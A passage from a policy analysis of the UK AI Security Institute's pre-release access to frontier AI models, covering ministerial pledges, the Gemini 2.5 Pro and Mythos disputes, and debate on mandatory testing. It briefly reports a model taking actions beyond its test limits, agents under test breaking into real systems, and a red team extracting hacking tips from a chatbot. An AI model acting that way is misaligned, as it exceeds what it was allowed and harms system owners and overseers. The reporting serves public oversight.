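The figure of 16 does not separate tests before release from tests after it. It presumably includes the public models that the Institute had examined in April, which the select committee counted as five and the Institute's October post as four. The other eleven or twelve could have been tested before or after release. Later totals do not separate the two either. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer from October of that year, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan put the total at over 30 models and said that the Institute tested both before and after deployment.

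The access contracts are also unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell what a company had promised or whether it accepted the form of access that Clifford had described to MPs. One developer might give testers a chat window for three days and another might give them a version of the model without safeguards for a month, and both would count as having provided access.

Some of the secrecy is justified. techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade association, noted that the Institute would withhold detailed results and methods to prevent manipulation. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But after each launch, the government could publish the model's name, the date the Institute received it and the date the public did without revealing a test question or a product plan.

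The government has chosen not to say whether the Institute got access to new models before release. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the Institute their most recent models before release, all of which were already public when the question was asked. Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". Donelan had used almost the same words two years earlier about models that might still have been secret.

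### Whether Donelan kept her six-month promise

According to Hansard, Donelan promised on 9 November 2023 that "the models" due in the next six months would be tested before deployment. If she meant that the Institute would test some of them, she was right. By March 2024 it had tested at least one frontier model before release. The only evidence for this is the government's word, but Hogarth's claim was specific and modest, and the developer could have contradicted it.

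If she meant the important new models from the companies at the summit, as most MPs would have understood her, the evidence is against her. Google's first Gemini models, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Meta's Llama 3 all came out within the six months. Soon after the period ended, Hogarth mentioned only one pre-deployment test, though he had every reason to report as many as he could. Bhatti referred to "systems", so there may have been a few more. Neither of them, nor Donelan in April, said that the Institute had tested every major model before its release, although Clark and Bryant had each given a minister the chance to say so.

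The Institute therefore probably missed some of the models that Donelan's statement covered. It is still unknown whether this was because developers refused access, because they offered it too late, or because 30 researchers could not test every model.

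## Disputes over access and legislation in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Google DeepMind admitted that the Institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its major models, only after release. The company released the model on 25 March and at first did not answer a press enquiry about whether it had shared it with governments for testing. A spokesperson later told TIME magazine that the company had given the model to the Institute and to outside testers, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

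The admission answered, for this model, a question that ministers had declined to answer about any model. It was also awkward for the testing agreement, because the chair's statement gave Britain a clearer role with Google DeepMind than with any other developer.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Google DeepMind from 60 UK parliamentarians of several parties, including Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. They accused the company of violating international pledges on safe development, and wrote that releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent". They asked the company to clarify its commitment. The company told TIME that outsiders had tested the model, which answered part of the complaint, but it conceded the point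 about timing.

The pledges were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and which cover safety frameworks and risk thresholds. They are more specific than the testing agreement, but they mostly concern what a company does itself. Each company also promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them, and to be open about how it was keeping to its framework, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed the commitments, although no Chinese company had joined the testing agreement.

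In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to less on government testing than British ministers said they had accepted in 2023. A company should take account of outside evaluations where appropriate and explain how, if at all, governments are involved in assessing its models. It could meet the second commitment by stating that no government was involved.

The parliamentarians therefore had a better case about openness than about access. Google had released a leading model without the safety information that people expected from the commitments. Its best defence was that it had labelled the March version "experimental", which is weak if the public can already use the model. But neither the Seoul text nor the chair's statement from Bletchley Park required Google DeepMind to give the Institute the model before 25 March. On access, the company fell short only of the firmer version of the agreement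 that Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, had described in 2024.

The company continued to cooperate despite the dispute. In September, Hersey (2025) wrote in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all still sharing models with the British and American testing bodies, though no rules required them to. He saw this as part of an attempt to avoid strict rules in both countries.

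### Access to Mythos

The voluntary system had its greatest success in April 2026. Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that the Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. The Institute published its findings six days after the announcement. In 2024 even its lightest tests took longer than six days, including reporting, so it probably received the model before the announcement.

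The Institute was focusing on cyberattacks at the time. That spring it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

Anthropic gave Britain access that it gave no other foreign government, although no law required it to. By then the Institute had about 100 staff and £360 million of public money, and Anthropic had good reason to want the Institute's opinion of a model that the company thought was dangerous.

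The Institute also tested a successor, Mythos 5, and reported on 4 August that the model had taken actions beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the testers had a version without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. This was deeper access than Matt Clifford had requested in 2023, when he asked for access to a model in its public form. It does not clearly show that the Institute had access before release, because Mythos 5 was already available in June, when the US government temporarily restricted its export.

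### The White House's request

On 1 September Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to the Institute first. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the Institute. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied that the Institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears of growing protectionism among American developers.

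The explanation that emerged three weeks later involved the US government more than Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays a Politico report of 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, had already reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from the two developers.

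The official's account does not fit every case neatly. The Institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the week of its release, which came two days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without the Institute testing it. The Americans may have already finished with Astra, or the White House may have applied its policy inconsistently. Jones does not say whether the Institute tested Astra before or after its release.

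The request affected more than one specialised model. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from the Institute until American officials had tested them. The Institute could presumably use the public versions like any other customer, but it could no longer warn the developers of a flaw before release.

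The administration then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the Institute models before release, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the interruption may have been longer, since Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without the Institute on 1 September. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the Institute was evaluating "the latest generation" of models, following work with developers and the US government. It did not name the models or say whether any were still unreleased.

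When Matt Rodda questioned Donelan in 2023 about companies leaving the scheme, neither discussed what would happen if a company's own government asked it to hold back.

### Which developers take part

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all supplied models, though not always before release. The position of Meta and xAI is much less clear. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that representatives of Meta appeared before MPs in October 2026 with the other three companies to explain how they work with the Institute. Their appearance suggests some relationship, but it does not show that Meta hands over unreleased models. Ministers have declined to clarify either company's position and have published no list of developers that do not take part.

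The Institute's totals suggest that it tested roughly as many models in its second year as in its first, but they don't help identify who is missing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add, citing the department's annual report for 2025–26, that pre-deployment evaluations identified dozens of vulnerabilities. This figure is more useful because it concerns testing before release and counts problems that a developer could fix, though one badly protected model could account for many of them.

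### What became of Labour's law

Labour had called for binding rules in opposition and at first kept to that in office. Peter Kyle, its first technology secretary after the 2024 election, said the party would work to make the companies' commitments mandatory, according to a briefing by the campaign group ControlAI. The government went further in its January 2025 reply to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, agreeing that AI needed its own legislation and promising to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025).

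The reply's promise to put the Institute on a statutory footing meant that an Act of Parliament would establish it. This would have made the Institute harder to abolish, but the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. Parliament could have passed such an Act without giving the Institute any right to demand a model. That right would have had to come from the binding rules, which the government had not yet published.

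Two written answers published by UK Parliament show how the government's language changed during 2025. In June an MP asked whether ministers would make pre-deployment testing mandatory. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied on 8 July that the government "will bring forward AI legislation", but did not say it would require testing. In October an MP asked ministers to assess how mandatory testing would affect risks to the public. Kanishka Narayan, who had become AI minister in September, answered that the Institute tested models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. He did not mention legislation or assess mandatory testing.

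By February 2026 Narayan was defending the voluntary arrangement as good enough. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti put it to him that Britain had no system of prior approval for AI like the one for medicines. He answered that regulators mostly check compliance after release, and that the Institute adds an understanding of the models beforehand. He called this combination "an appropriate starting position". Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether he still planned to put the Institute on a statutory footing. Narayan said that its access to models before deployment was "unparalleled globally", and that he had seen no reason to reform its design to improve that access.

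His argument was reasonable at the time, and Mythos seemed to confirm it two months later. But it was based on how good the access was rather than how secure it was. A decision in Washington interrupted that access in September.

By then several incidents had renewed discussion of legislation. Over the summer, AI agents under test had broken into real systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Three days later, Narayan's statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), listed money for incident response, new security guidance and a Bill on cyber security, but no duty on developers to submit models for testing. On 23 September Narayan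 (2026) wrote to another committee chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Narayan (2026) took a firmer tone in October, promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". The changes the government announced that day were narrower. It would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services, such as hospitals, from AI systems that escape human control, and it would look at how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. Officials would learn about a dangerous model through incident reporting after something had gone wrong, but this would not give the Institute access to the model before release. Narayan also told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, but he announced no penalty for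 those that did.

In the same speech he compared the Institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Donelan had argued much the same in December 2023. But the comparison weakens the case for the voluntary approach, because Parliament gave the factory inspectors a legal right to enter the mills.

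No general AI law had followed by 18 November 2026, when Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*. The report concludes that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, and lists the lack of "statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps. The committee praised the Institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or that a company will act when its own assessment of a model differs from the Institute's. The committee therefore treated access and the power to stop a release as separate gaps. A law that guaranteed access could still leave a developer free to ignore the testers' findings.

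### Whether compulsion would work better

Supporters of the voluntary system argue that it gives the Institute a working relationship with developers. Narayan, quoted in Computer Weekly, said the purpose was to work directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before the systems are widely used. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at the Institute, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Such work goes better when a developer's engineers answer questions and supply a version without safeguards. A company compelled by law might hand over only what the law specified and refer other requests to its lawyers.

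That is a real risk, but it is mainly a reason to draft a law carefully. A minimum duty would not prevent a company from offering more, and developers would still have a reason to cooperate because they would need the government's knowledge of extreme threats.

Critics reply that under the present system the company decides which model to share, when and on what terms. Google DeepMind gave the Institute its model after release, and Anthropic shared Mythos but not Mythos 5.1. The terms are harder to judge from outside, though the New York Times reported that the Institute's researchers do not learn how developers train their leading models. An institute that depends on goodwill may also hesitate to criticise the companies that supply it. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the Institute published its unflattering findings about Mythos 5.

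Of the two main disputes, the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro is the better argument for a law. A duty to give the Institute a model some weeks before its British release would have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, which a London company helped to build and which the British public could use. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic, an American company, had offered that model only to American organisations. A broader duty could have forced Anthropic to choose between the British and American governments, and it would probably have obeyed the American one, which had restricted its exports in June. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

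A British law would therefore be most useful against a developer that is merely late or reluctant, and least useful when a foreign government objects. When one does, Britain has to rely on diplomacy, which seems to have worked in October.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri draw a different lesson from September, that the Institute should depend less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing firms grow and that it do more research on subjects such as verifying developers' claims. This would leave it with useful work if a company or the White House withheld a model again. But the firms would also need early access to test models before release, and they would have no more power than the Institute to insist on it.
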